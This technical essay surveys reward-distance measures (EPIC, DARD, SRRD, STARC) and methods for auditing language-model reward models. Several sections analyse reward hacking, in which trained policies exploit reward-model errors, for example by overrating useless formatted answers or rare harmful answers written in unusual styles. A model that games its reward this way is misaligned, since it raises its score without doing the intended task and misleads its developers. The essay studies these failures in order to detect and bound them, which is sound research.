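Here *S*₁ follows *s*′, *S*₂ follows *s*, *S*₃ is any starting state in the data, and *S*₄, *S*₅ and *S*₆ follow *S*₃, *S*₁ and *S*₂ respectively. The first line removes the potentials of *s* and *s*′ but leaves the average potentials of *S*₁ to *S*₄. Each term in the second line cancels one of these four. The second line also introduces the potentials of *S*₅ and *S*₆, which cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As with EPIC, the distance is the Pearson distance between the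 canonical rewards. The computation required grows as fast as DARD's.

If we know the whole reward function, SRRD removes shaping completely. The paper also proves a regret bound like EPIC's, but with a constant of 32 instead of 16, because SRRD's canonical reward has eight terms and EPIC's has four.

For incomplete data, the guarantee limits the leftover shaping as a share of the largest value the canonical reward could take. If *M* is the largest potential and *Z* the largest unshaped reward, this share is at most *M*/(3*Z*) for SRRD, 2*M*/(3*Z*) for DARD and *M*/*Z* for EPIC. These bounds make SRRD look better than the proof justifies. The proof allows leftover shaping of up to 2*M* for all three distances, then divides it by 6*Z* for SRRD, 3*Z* for DARD and 2*Z* for EPIC. SRRD's divisor is the largest because more terms remain in its formula, but those terms raise only the limit on the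 canonical reward, not necessarily its actual size. The paper acknowledges that the distances may not perform in this order in practice.

Discounting can give SRRD an advantage that doesn't appear in the proof, because the proof sets γ to 1. The leftover is at most (1 + γ)*M* for EPIC, (γ + γ²)*M* for DARD and (γ² + γ³)*M* for SRRD. With γ = 0.7, as in the paper's sparsity tests, these bounds are 1.7*M*, 1.19*M* and 0.83*M*. With γ = 0.99, all three are close to 2*M*.

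The theorem also assumes that the data include nearly all transitions from *S*₁ to *S*₅. On the grid, *S*₁ covers the four neighbours of a square, and *S*₅ covers the nine squares that are one move from at least one of those neighbours. Only 16 of the 36 pairs of an *S*₁ square and an *S*₅ square are one move apart, so the assumption fails even with perfect exploration.

### How well SRRD works

The paper compared samples of a reward function with samples of a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was zero. On a 20 by 20 grid and in a bouncing-ball task of the same size, SRRD's estimates approached zero with less data than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, the data covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions, and EPIC did little better than a Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

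But SRRD's estimates can still be far from zero for equivalent rewards. In another test, on a 15 by 15 grid, the paper compared two shaped samples of the same reward, so the true distance was zero. SRRD put them 0.58 apart even when the data contained every possible transition, so collecting more data would not have helped. With partial data, it gave 0.56 to 0.64. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. Unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, so all three distances made equivalent rewards look almost unrelated. The paper uses 0.58, rather than zero, as the benchmark for its other estimates in this test.

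A biased distance can still help tell rewards apart. The paper inferred reward functions from the behaviour of different agents, then predicted which agent each held-out reward came from, using the labels of the nearest known rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for rewards inferred with one standard method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

| Domain | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
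|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 82.3 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| Bouncing balls | 41.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 56.3 |
| Drone combat | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| StarCraft II | 75.1 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 68.2 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| Robot manipulation | 85.9 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 91.8 |
| Hospital records | 56.5 | 60.7 | 57.6 | 63.3 |

Across seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. The gains were often small, with a median of about 2 percentage points over EPIC, and they depend on shaping being the main difference between rewards. With added random noise up to five times as large as the largest reward, all the distances did about as badly as comparing rewards without canonicalisation.

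Another option is to predict the missing rewards from the recorded ones. In the paper's tests, linear regression improved the estimates when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but worsened them when the reward was random or sinusoidal.

### The cost of a value function

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* leaves STARC out of its experiments because calculating its value function is an iterative process that can take about as much computation as finding an optimal policy by value iteration, a standard planning method. The paper describes this as somewhat contradictory, since the purpose of comparing rewards directly is to avoid that computation.

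In Skalse and colleagues' procedure, however, the policy is fixed and need not be good, so we don't have to search for good behaviour and risk failing to find it. In a small environment, we only have to solve one set of linear equations for each reward. In a larger one, we can record the policy's behaviour once and reuse the recordings for every reward, whereas we would have to train a separate optimal policy for each one. The objection is stronger when a neural network has to learn each value function, because training takes time and the result may be inaccurate.

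Skalse and colleagues also suggest calculating the value function in a different environment where this is easy. Their argument works for shaping but not for successor redistribution. In the fair-coin machine from earlier, the canonical version of a reward of 1 for heads and −1 for tails should be zero. Suppose we take the value function from the machine where the left button always gives heads, with a policy that always presses left. With γ = 0.9, both states have a value of 10, and the canonical reward becomes 0 − 10 + 9 = −1 everywhere. We should therefore calculate the value function in the environment where we want to compare the rewards.

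### Zero measured as 0.90

Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances for Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. The true reward penalises large movements and distance from a target. They trained a network to predict the value of random actions under each reward, then sampled transitions to estimate the distances. They didn't halve the result, so the distances can range from 0 to 2.

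| Reward compared with the true one | Correct distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second, less important target added | Unknown | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negated reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but the one for the shaped copy should be zero. Skalse and colleagues think errors add up when they should cancel because the estimate sums absolute values. Some of the errors probably come from the value networks. If a network's prediction for each state is off by *e*(*s*), the canonical reward is off by the average of γ*e*(*S*′) − *e*(*s*), which is shaping with *e* as the potential. If the errors in the two canonical rewards are independent and equally large, an estimate of 0.90 means that each error is about 0.8 times the size of the canonical reward.

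On a modified version of the same arm, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* reports a distance of 0.000 between a reward and its shaped copy with both EPIC and DARD. Both estimates use the same sampled states in every average, so the shaping cancels exactly even in a small batch, as long as we can query the reward on every transition the formula requires.

Skalse and colleagues say that the inflated distances are not a fundamental problem for ranking rewards, which may be true when the rewards are as different as these. But if equivalent rewards can appear 0.90 apart, the inflation can easily hide small differences between two good candidates, and it may make a reward look worse than it is if its value function is harder to learn. The estimates are also of little use for a regret bound, which is informative only at small distances.

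### Checking an estimate against known distances

We know that 0.90 is an error only because Skalse and colleagues included a reward whose distance they knew. An auditor can do the same by measuring four control rewards along with the pair of interest. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, their correct distances from the original reward are:

| Control | Correct distance | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
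| Shaped copy | 0 | Whether the estimate removes shaping |
| Rescaled copy | 0 | Whether scale affects the estimate, for example by making a value network harder to train |
| Random reward | About 0.71 | What unrelated rewards look like |
| Negated reward | 1 | Whether errors compress the range |

In the Reacher experiment, the reward with a second target is three quarters of the way from the shaped copy to the random reward. This relative position is more informative than 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 2, but it doesn't give the true distance.

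Some controls can pass automatically. The canonicalisations in EPIC, DARD and SRRD are linear, so on the same samples a rescaled copy of a reward is always at distance 0 from the original and a negated copy at distance 1, even if canonicalisation removes none of the shaping. To make the test meaningful, we should add shaping to these copies too and draw new samples for each. The shaping that remains after canonicalisation grows in proportion to the amount added, so it makes sense to try several amounts, up to the largest that the learned rewards might plausibly contain.

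We also need to know how much the estimates vary from sample to sample. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* repeated the process five times, including data collection and reward learning. With random actions on the arm, EPIC ranked the rewards learned from preferences and from labels in the wrong order, but its two distances were just 0.017 apart. Their standard errors were 0.004 and 0.011, so if the two estimates are independent, the gap is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. DARD's gap was smaller, at 0.014, but it was almost five standard errors.

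Drawing new samples from one dataset shows whether the sample is large enough, but not how much the distance would vary if the reward were learned again. In the paper's test of this, EPIC's estimates for a reward learned from real transitions varied more than DARD's, because EPIC uses the reward's unreliable values on impossible transitions. With small samples of random behaviour in the bouncing-ball task, the distance was often undefined because every sampled reward was zero.

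Changing the coverage distribution can change the estimated distance far more than drawing a new sample from the same distribution. On the arm, the DARD distance for the reward learned from labels was 0.050 when the transitions came from random actions and 0.184 when they came from an expert, with standard errors of 0.002 and 0.012. We should report the results for each distribution separately, since an average would describe neither kind of behaviour.

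## Auditing a language model's reward model

When a language model answers one question at a time, its reward model is easier to audit than a robot's reward function because the episode ends after the answer, so there are no transition probabilities to estimate. None of the studies cited in this section applies EPIC or STARC to a language model's reward model. For single answers, both distances in their usual form can be computed by subtracting each reward model's average score for a prompt from its scores for the answers to that prompt, then taking the Pearson distance between the two sets of results. This requires only prompts, answers and the two models' scores.

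The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the reference, which can be human labels, a second reward model or a stronger judge.
2. Choose the prompts and the policy that supplies the answers, with several answers per prompt.
3. Score every answer, and subtract each model's average score for the prompt.
4. Compute a distance that suits the way the developer will use the scores.
5. Compute the same distance between retrained copies of the reward model, to see how much of it is chance.
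6. Read the pairs of answers that contribute most to the distance.

### The reference

Developers who train a reward model usually don't have access to the true reward, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. An auditor therefore needs a substitute to compare the model with, and each kind of substitute has its own errors.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, illustrates the noise in human labels with a dataset in which people judged whether an article supports its summary, and two raters agreed 73% of the time. If each rater errs independently with probability *q*, they agree with probability (1 − *q*)² + *q*², so *q* is about 16%. A perfect reward model would then score only 84% against one rater's labels, and a true accuracy difference of 10 points between two reward models would be measured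 as 6.8. If the raters disagree because they want different things, their labels don't reflect a single ranking that an audit could recover.

AI judges are more consistent, but not necessarily right. On the same task, two strong reasoning models agreed 89% of the time, but the AI judges that Gehrmann tested matched the human labels only 70 to 74% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features. A reward model trained on such a judge's labels may have learned the same features, so its agreement with the judge would be weak evidence of quality.

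When the reference is a second reward model, the distance shows how much the two differ but not which is better. Knowing how much they differ is often enough for a developer to decide whether an upgrade needs closer testing.

### Prompts and answers

Candidate reward models can rank in the opposite order when they are tested on answers from a different source. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy they were about to train and from a public dataset. They then measured each model's accuracy, the share of pairs it orders correctly, on both kinds of answer.

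| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The model in the last row performs best on the public dataset and worst on the answers it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without improving.

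Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found much less benefit than Razin did from measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. Accuracy on the policy's answers didn't consistently predict the outcome of training any better than accuracy on other models' answers. The two results are probably compatible. Random label flips are likely to make a reward model less accurate on more or less all answers, so the damage will show up whichever answers are used, whereas Razin's models were accurate on different kinds of answers. In practice, the reward models being compared usually have different training data, so the policy's own answers seem the safer choice.

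Wen and colleagues also found that the choice of test prompts matters. When reward models picked the best of several answers to mathematics prompts, their accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the result, while their accuracy on other subjects had a correlation of at most 0.34. An auditor should therefore use prompts from the intended application. For the same labelling budget, testing more answers per prompt predicted the result better than testing more prompts.

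### Centring and scaling

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, define centring as subtracting from each answer's score the prompt's average score under the policy that supplies the answers. This removes the per-prompt constants and leaves the difference in score between any two answers to the same prompt unchanged. They also use the identity that if *u* and *u*′ are two independent draws from the same distribution, the average of (*u* − *u*′)² is twice the variance of *u*.

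Applied to an audit, the identity turns the Pearson distance into a sum over pairs. Suppose we scale both models' centred scores to have variance 1, and let *g* and *h* be the gaps that the two models put between two random answers to the same prompt. The Pearson distance *D* then satisfies

*D*² = (average of (*g* − *h*)²) / 8.

Like the swap distance, this adds up disagreements about pairs, but each pair counts according to how much the models differ on the gap between its two answers. The auditor can also use it to choose which pairs to read. In the running example, with equal weight on the three answers, the pair *b* and *c* contributes two thirds of Model 2's squared distance from the true utilities. The other two pairs, which Model 2 orders correctly but with the wrong gaps, contribute a sixth each.

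The scaling should match the training method. Using one scale for all prompts gives more weight to prompts whose answers differ a lot in score, as many training methods do. GRPO, another common method, divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, so for GRPO it makes sense to scale each prompt separately. If the developer uses the same penalty β for every reward model, the scale of the scores affects training, so we should not rescale the centred scores.

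### Chance and direction

Two copies of a reward model trained with different random seeds won't give identical scores. If their centred scores have a correlation of 0.9, their Pearson distance is 0.22, which looks large on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two different models each correlate at 0.9 with their own copies and at 0.72 with each other. The standard correction for measurement noise divides 0.72 by √(0.9 × 0.9), which gives 0.8. This reduces the distance between the models from 0.37 to 0.32, so most of it is not due to chance.

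Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, built a control of this kind. They retrained a reward model on its own preference probabilities to get a "placebo", then trained eight more versions with altered labels for chosen features, such as headings or lists. They measured how much the score fell when they deleted a feature. For features they had not altered, this fall differed from the placebo's by about 0.065 standard deviations. They accepted a change in a main feature as real only if it was at least three times that size. All their models share one seed and one order of training data, so an auditor who wants to know whether a difference would persist after retraining should vary those too.

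A distance doesn't show what the models disagree about. Reading the top pairs helps, and Wang and colleagues offer a way to make the reading systematic. Let Δ*r* be the new model's score for an answer minus the old model's, and *f* a feature of the answer, such as its length. They predict that switching to the new model changes the policy's average *f* by approximately

κ × (average over prompts of the covariance of *f* and Δ*r*),

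where κ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. If the new model gives longer answers a bigger increase in score than shorter answers to the same prompt, the policy's answers should get longer. They needed only 16 answers to each of 200 prompts.

The forecasts were fixed before 54 training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. In two of the eight altered versions of the reward model, answers grew until many hit the length limit, and the planned analysis excluded those versions. For the other six, the covariance forecast got the direction of change right in all 20 cases where it was stable across starting points, and it explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. A forecast from the reward attached to individual features explained only 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length. For three real upgrades of the reward model, the covariance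 forecast explained 66% without refitting.

### Pairwise accuracy is a ranking distance

Benchmarks usually report accuracy rather than distance, but the two are closely related. Let *w* be the probability that a benchmark samples a given prompt and pair of answers. Without ties,

1 − accuracy = Σ *w* × (1 if the model and the reference order the pair differently, otherwise 0).

This is Kemeny's distance with a weight on each pair, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, except in how it treats ties. Razin and colleagues count a pair that only one side ties as a full error, while Kemeny counts it as half. This could matter for a judge that marks answers out of ten and often gives two the same mark.

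The weights given to pairs can affect a benchmark's result more than the model does. Models 1 and 2 each reverse one pair out of three, so they have the same Kemeny distance. But suppose the benchmark draws pairs of different answers from the earlier language model, which outputs *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%. The pair *b* and *c* then makes up two thirds of the sample, and *a* and *b* a ninth. Model 1, which reverses *a* and *b*, is therefore 89% accurate, while Model 2, which reverses *b* and *c*, is 33% accurate.

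Accuracy shares the weaknesses of other ranking distances. It ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, so Model 3 and Razin's squeezed reward model both get 100%. It counts harmless and dangerous errors alike, and it can't reflect errors on pairs that nobody sampled.

*RewardBench 2* differs from pair counting in two ways. In most of its subsets, Malik and colleagues give the reward model one correct answer and three wrong ones and check whether the correct one scores highest, so a random scorer gets 25%. This measures disagreement about choices from a menu of four, as Baldiga and Green's distances do. In another subset, questions have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the score also depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. That score therefore partly reflects strength of preference.

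### Models that output preferences

Some judges don't score answers one at a time. They read two answers and output the probability that the first is better. We can compare two such preference models, *P* and *Q*, by the average of

|*P*(*y* preferred to *y*′) − *Q*(*y* preferred to *y*′)|

over pairs of answers. If every probability is 0, ½ or 1, this is Kemeny's distance up to a change of unit.

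We can also use this distance for reward models by converting scores to probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, but the result then depends on the scale of the scores. Over the three pairs in the running example, the average distance from the true utilities *R* is 0.03 for Model 1, 0.28 for Model 2 and 0.34 for 100*R*. That is the right order for predicting how often people will choose each answer, but not for choosing a policy to maximise reward, since *R* and 100*R* rank all policies the same way.

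Preference models can also be circular. One that perfectly predicted the votes of the 60 voters with circular majorities would give *a* a 55% chance of beating *b*, *b* a 70% chance of beating *c*, and *c* a 58% chance of beating *a*. No scores can reproduce these probabilities, because under Bradley–Terry the log-odds of *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* always add up to zero, and here all three are positive. A reward model trained on equally many comparisons of each pair would rank the options by their total wins, putting *b* first, then *a*, then *c*, which reverses the majority for *a* over *b*.

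If a judge's preferences are circular, converting them to scores before comparing them can hide them completely. For example, if a judge prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, each with probability 60%, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the judge looks indifferent. It is safer to compare the probabilities directly and to check for circularity by summing the log-odds around triples of answers.

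The comparison should also be made at the level of individual answers. Frick and colleagues used judges to rank 20 language models by how often their answers won. One group of AI judges ranked the models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, yet agreed with only 69% of people's individual votes. Frick and colleagues also trained policies on nine reward models. A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of answers was the best predictor of how much people liked the resulting policy, while how well it ranked the 20 language models had almost no correlation with how much they liked it.

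### Do these measures predict trained behaviour?

The four studies in the table measured policy performance in different ways. Wen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement in true reward each policy achieved. Malik and colleagues used average scores on standard tests of ability, Frick and colleagues used human votes, and Razin and colleagues used the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. PPO, DPO and policy gradient are ways of training the policy.

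| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Measure | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-*n* | Accuracy | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Accuracy | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | *RewardBench 2* score | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Accuracy in the weakest categories | 0.80 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Policy gradient | Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.28 |
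| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Policy gradient | Variance of the scores | 0.83 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Policy gradient | Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

Accuracy predicts best-of-*n* performance fairly well, as expected, since only the order of the sampled answers affects which one wins. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-*n*. Training also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. The negative correlation in Razin's experiment is partly by design, because one of the six reward models was the squeezed one, which had perfect accuracy and very little variance.

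Accuracy also seems more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing among decent ones. Among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, those that suited the policy and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all led to about the same final performance. In Frick's experiment, all nine reward models were popular and did well on an earlier benchmark, but four left the policy with a slightly lower human rating than it had before training, though the differences were within the margin of error. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, which Frick and colleagues attribute to policies exploiting any weakness in the reward model.

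Accuracy counts all errors equally, which may be part of the problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves for a simplified policy that some errors speed up learning. If the policy is likely to give a mediocre answer and unlikely to give the best one, training can get stuck near the mediocre answer for a very long time, so scoring that answer too low can help. Model 3 makes this type of error by undervaluing *b*, which the language model gives three times as often as the better answer *a*. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do to training. These usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak.

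When a judge writes out its reasoning before choosing, checking that reasoning seems to help predict how well trained policies perform. *R-Align* (2026) reports that accuracy on the final choice predicted their performance only weakly. A score that also checked whether the reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.947 with performance on one benchmark.

### When the answers come only from the untrained model

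Training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including some that the untrained model almost never gives. Suppose a fourth answer, *d*, is long and full of headings but useless, so its true utility is 0. The untrained model gives it once in 10,000 responses. The reward model scores *a*, *b* and *c* correctly but gives *d* a score of 2.

An auditor who samples 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing *d*. Even when calculated from the exact probabilities, the reward model's Pearson distance from the true utility is only 0.02, and its accuracy is above 99.9%. But with a penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy for this reward model outputs *d* 91% of the time, and the average true utility falls from 0.37 before training to 0.08.

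Shang and colleagues prove that a reward model's errors on answers the starting policy rarely gives have a negligible effect over a fixed length of training. The probability below which an answer counts as rare enough falls exponentially as training gets longer. An audit on answers from the starting policy may therefore be accurate for a short run but useless for a long one.

Wang and colleagues observed such a change when they used the starting answers to forecast how each altered reward model would affect the gap between its original version's scores and those of stronger judges. The forecast ranking of the six versions had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200, when the order was almost reversed. A short trial run would not have helped, because the actual ranking at step 25 was also nearly the reverse of the one at step 200.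 The three real upgrades kept their order throughout. The policy had moved furthest after edits that lowered the score for headings, but only exploratory analyses link this to the reversal.

Best-of-*n* tests can miss problems in a similar way, because they select only from the untrained model's outputs. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed about equally well in best-of-*n*, but under PPO, performance with two of them quickly fell because of reward hacking.

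Auditing only the trained policy's answers can be just as misleading. The table shows the accuracy of Models 1 and 2 on pairs of different answers, first from the untrained model and then from the best policy for each reward model with β = 0.1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the untrained model's answers | 89% | 33% |
| Accuracy on its own trained policy's answers | 0.1% | 99.99% |
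| Average true utility of the trained policy | 0.91 | 0.31 |

The policy trained on Model 2 gives the useless answer *c* 69% of the time. It almost never gives *b*, so the pair that Model 2 gets wrong almost never appears in the sample. Model 1's policy nearly always gives *a* or *b*, the only pair that Model 1 gets wrong, but this error does little harm.

An auditor should therefore report separate distances for answers from before training and from one or more checkpoints. Wang and colleagues recommend recomputing their covariance at a checkpoint and tracking how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If no trained policy exists yet, we can sample many answers to each prompt and examine the highest-scoring ones. Taking 32 samples instead of one raises the chance of finding *d* on a given prompt from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 300, so a few thousand prompts would probably reveal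 it. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards can fail when used to train a fresh policy, and they argue for more tests of this kind.

### Testing for lost confidence

The measures so far compare a reward model with something else. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward model with itself, before and after a change to the text that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Five of its ten changes are to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five are to the answers, such as synonyms, added length, Markdown formatting or translation.

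For each labelled pair, the audit uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compute the reward model's confidence in the better answer before and after the change. The drop is the first confidence minus the second, and the effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether chance could explain the result, the audit randomly flips the signs of the drops many times and counts how often the flipped data give a test statistic at least as large as the original. A reward model fails if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the user chooses.

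They tested 26 reward models on chat prompts, and 22 lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one change. Translating the answers caused a significant loss in all 22. A high benchmark score did not prevent these losses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average benchmark score in Malik and colleagues' table of top models, 84.1, but it lost a significant amount of confidence under six of the ten changes. An older Skywork model based on Gemma scored 75.8 and had no significant losses.

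To check whether the test predicts behaviour, Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low risk and five with high risk. They used each one to train one policy on clean text and another on altered text, then asked GPT-5 which policy gave better answers. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of the policy trained on altered text was −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is across all reward models. The experiment also measures how much altered text worsens a policy, rather than the policy's overall quality.

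A reward model can pass this test and still be far from the reference. One that gives every answer the same score always has a confidence of 50%, so it never loses any. Conversely, a model may match the reference perfectly on clean text but fail the test when users make typing errors. The test also ignores gains in confidence, which matter to an auditor worried about a bias towards formatting. The top Skywork model became more confident when answers were longer (effect size −0.38) or had Markdown formatting (−0.49).

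The effect size can also be misleading, because it depends on how consistent the drops are. If confidence falls by 0.2 percentage points on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect size is 2, far above any in Zang's table, although the change would hardly matter in practice.

We can measure changes in both directions, and preserve their actual size, by treating the reward model before and after the change as two preference models and averaging the absolute differences between their probabilities. This also works for judges that only compare pairs, as long as they output probabilities. Zang and colleagues say their own method is less suited to such judges because it relies on continuous scores.

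## Bounding regret when the learned reward is wrong

The reward model that overrated the useless answer *d* was almost perfectly accurate on the untrained language model's answers, because that model gives *d* only once in 10,000 responses. Training on this reward model still produced a bad policy. The average error on a dataset weights each answer by how often it appears in the data. If a policy gives an answer 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data, an error on that answer counts 1,000 times as much toward the policy's value as toward the average error.

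A measured error bounds regret only if we also limit how far the policy moves from the data. EPIC's bound does this with its factor *K*, which is often so large that the bound is useless.

### How small the error has to be

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) define the distance between the learned and the true reward as their average absolute difference over a data distribution *D* of states and actions, divided by the range of the true reward. When this distance, or error, is low but regret is high, they call it an error-regret mismatch. In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri defines *D* as safe, for a chosen error ε and regret *L*, if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with an error of at most ε has relative regret below *L*.

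If *D* gives every state and action some probability, it is safe whenever

ε < [(1 − γ)/√2] × [(max *J* − min *J*)/(max *R* − min *R*)] × min *D* × *L*,

where min *D* is the probability of the rarest state and action.

The case of a single question, where (1 − γ) times the ratio of the ranges is 1, shows where min *D* comes from. For an answer with a regret of *L* to look best, the reward model has to close a gap of *L* between that answer and the best one. The smallest average error that does this comes from misjudging only the rarer of the two answers, and it is at least min *D* × *L*. Any smaller error is therefore safe. The general bound is stricter by a factor of √2, and Fluri and colleagues show that it can't be loosened by more than that factor.

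In the example with *d*, guaranteeing a regret below 10% requires an average error below 0.000007. The table shows each reward model's actual error, measured on the untrained model's answers, and the regret of the best policy for that reward model when training has no penalty.

| Reward model | Average error | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (swaps *a* and *b*) | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 (swaps *b* and *c*) | 0.81 | 0 |
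| Model that overrates *d* | 0.0002 | 1 |

The model with the smallest error has the largest regret, and the model with the largest error has no regret. A large error can also be harmless because this distance includes differences that don't affect the policy. For example, adding 5 to every score would raise the error to about 5 without changing any policy.

We can compute the bound if we know the ranges and the probability of the rarest combination of state and action, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows. A maze with 100 squares and 4 moves has 400 combinations, so the rarest has a probability of at most 1/400. To guarantee a regret below 10%, the error must be below 0.00018, even if the data cover the maze evenly. A language model has so many possible answers that the required error is practically zero.

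### Why more data or a penalty may not help

Fluri and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error ε, a data distribution *D* is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least *L* and *D* gives a total probability below ε to everything that policy does. A reward model can then give its top score to that policy's behaviour and be perfect everywhere else. Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose developers train the reward model to penalise harmful answers. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space would be very rare in the training data, so a reward model could score it highly with almost no increase in its average error.

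Collecting examples of a harmful style doesn't necessarily make the data distribution safe. If there are 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, any distribution gives at least one of them a probability of 1% or less, so no distribution is safe when ε is 1%.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, but this helps only partly. If the data cover everything, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference is already optimal for the penalised true reward. But for any fixed error, the guarantee fails if each prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough. The same failure occurs with the KL penalty used in standard language model training.

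A KL penalty is weak against rare answers because the score needed to overcome it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. With β = 0.1, a score of 2.2 for *d* is enough for the best policy to choose *d* 99% of the time. If *d* were 10,000 times rarer, a score of 3.1 would be enough, and the reward model's average error would be about 7,000 times smaller.

All these results concern the worst case. One bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that nobody knows how many real failures have this cause. Without a penalty, *D* is safe exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, but writing them down requires the true reward, the transition probabilities and a list of bad policies. The results show that a low test error doesn't guarantee low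 regret, but they give little indication of how often reward learning fails.

### Correlation under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose a reward because it seems to track their goal under familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable substitute for short commutes as long as people drive normally. The paper calls a reward an *r*-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of *r* > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns. The paper reports reward hacking in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in language model training. In each case, the correlation was positive under the base policy but broke down under optimisation.

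They prove that the proxy's value minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty depends on the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy:

χ² = Σ μ(*s*, *a*)²/μ₀(*s*, *a*) − 1,

where μ and μ₀ are the shares of discounted time that the two policies spend on each state and action.

We can derive a bound of this kind from the definition of correlation. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The true reward is then *r* times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy and has standard deviation √(1 − *r*²). Changing the policy changes the first part by *r* times the gain in proxy value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can lower the remainder's average by at most √(1 − *r*²) × √χ². Therefore

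true gain ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √[(1 − *r*²)χ²].

In the example with *d*, the correlation is 0.999. The policy trained with β = 0.1, which gives *d* 91% of the time, has a KL divergence of 8.2 from the untrained model and a χ² of about 8,300. χ² is much larger because it depends on the ratio of the policy's probability of giving an answer to the untrained model's, while KL depends on the logarithm of that ratio. The bound allows average true utility to fall by up to 0.288, and it actually falls by 0.287.

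The policy with the highest lower bound instead gives *a* 98% of the time and *d* 2%, for an average true utility of 0.98. Raising the KL penalty to β = 0.25 would also have helped, giving an average of 0.88. The advantage of the bound is that *r* determines how strong the penalty should be.

This approach works only if the base policy gives some probability to everything the new policy does, because χ² is infinite otherwise. The constants are simple, and a developer can estimate *r* by collecting true labels for the base policy's behaviour. But a sample of 1,000 answers would probably not contain *d*. The estimated correlation would then be 1 and the penalty would be zero, so the developer needs a cautious estimate of *r* rather than the best guess. As in an audit, it also helps to subtract each reward's average for a prompt first.

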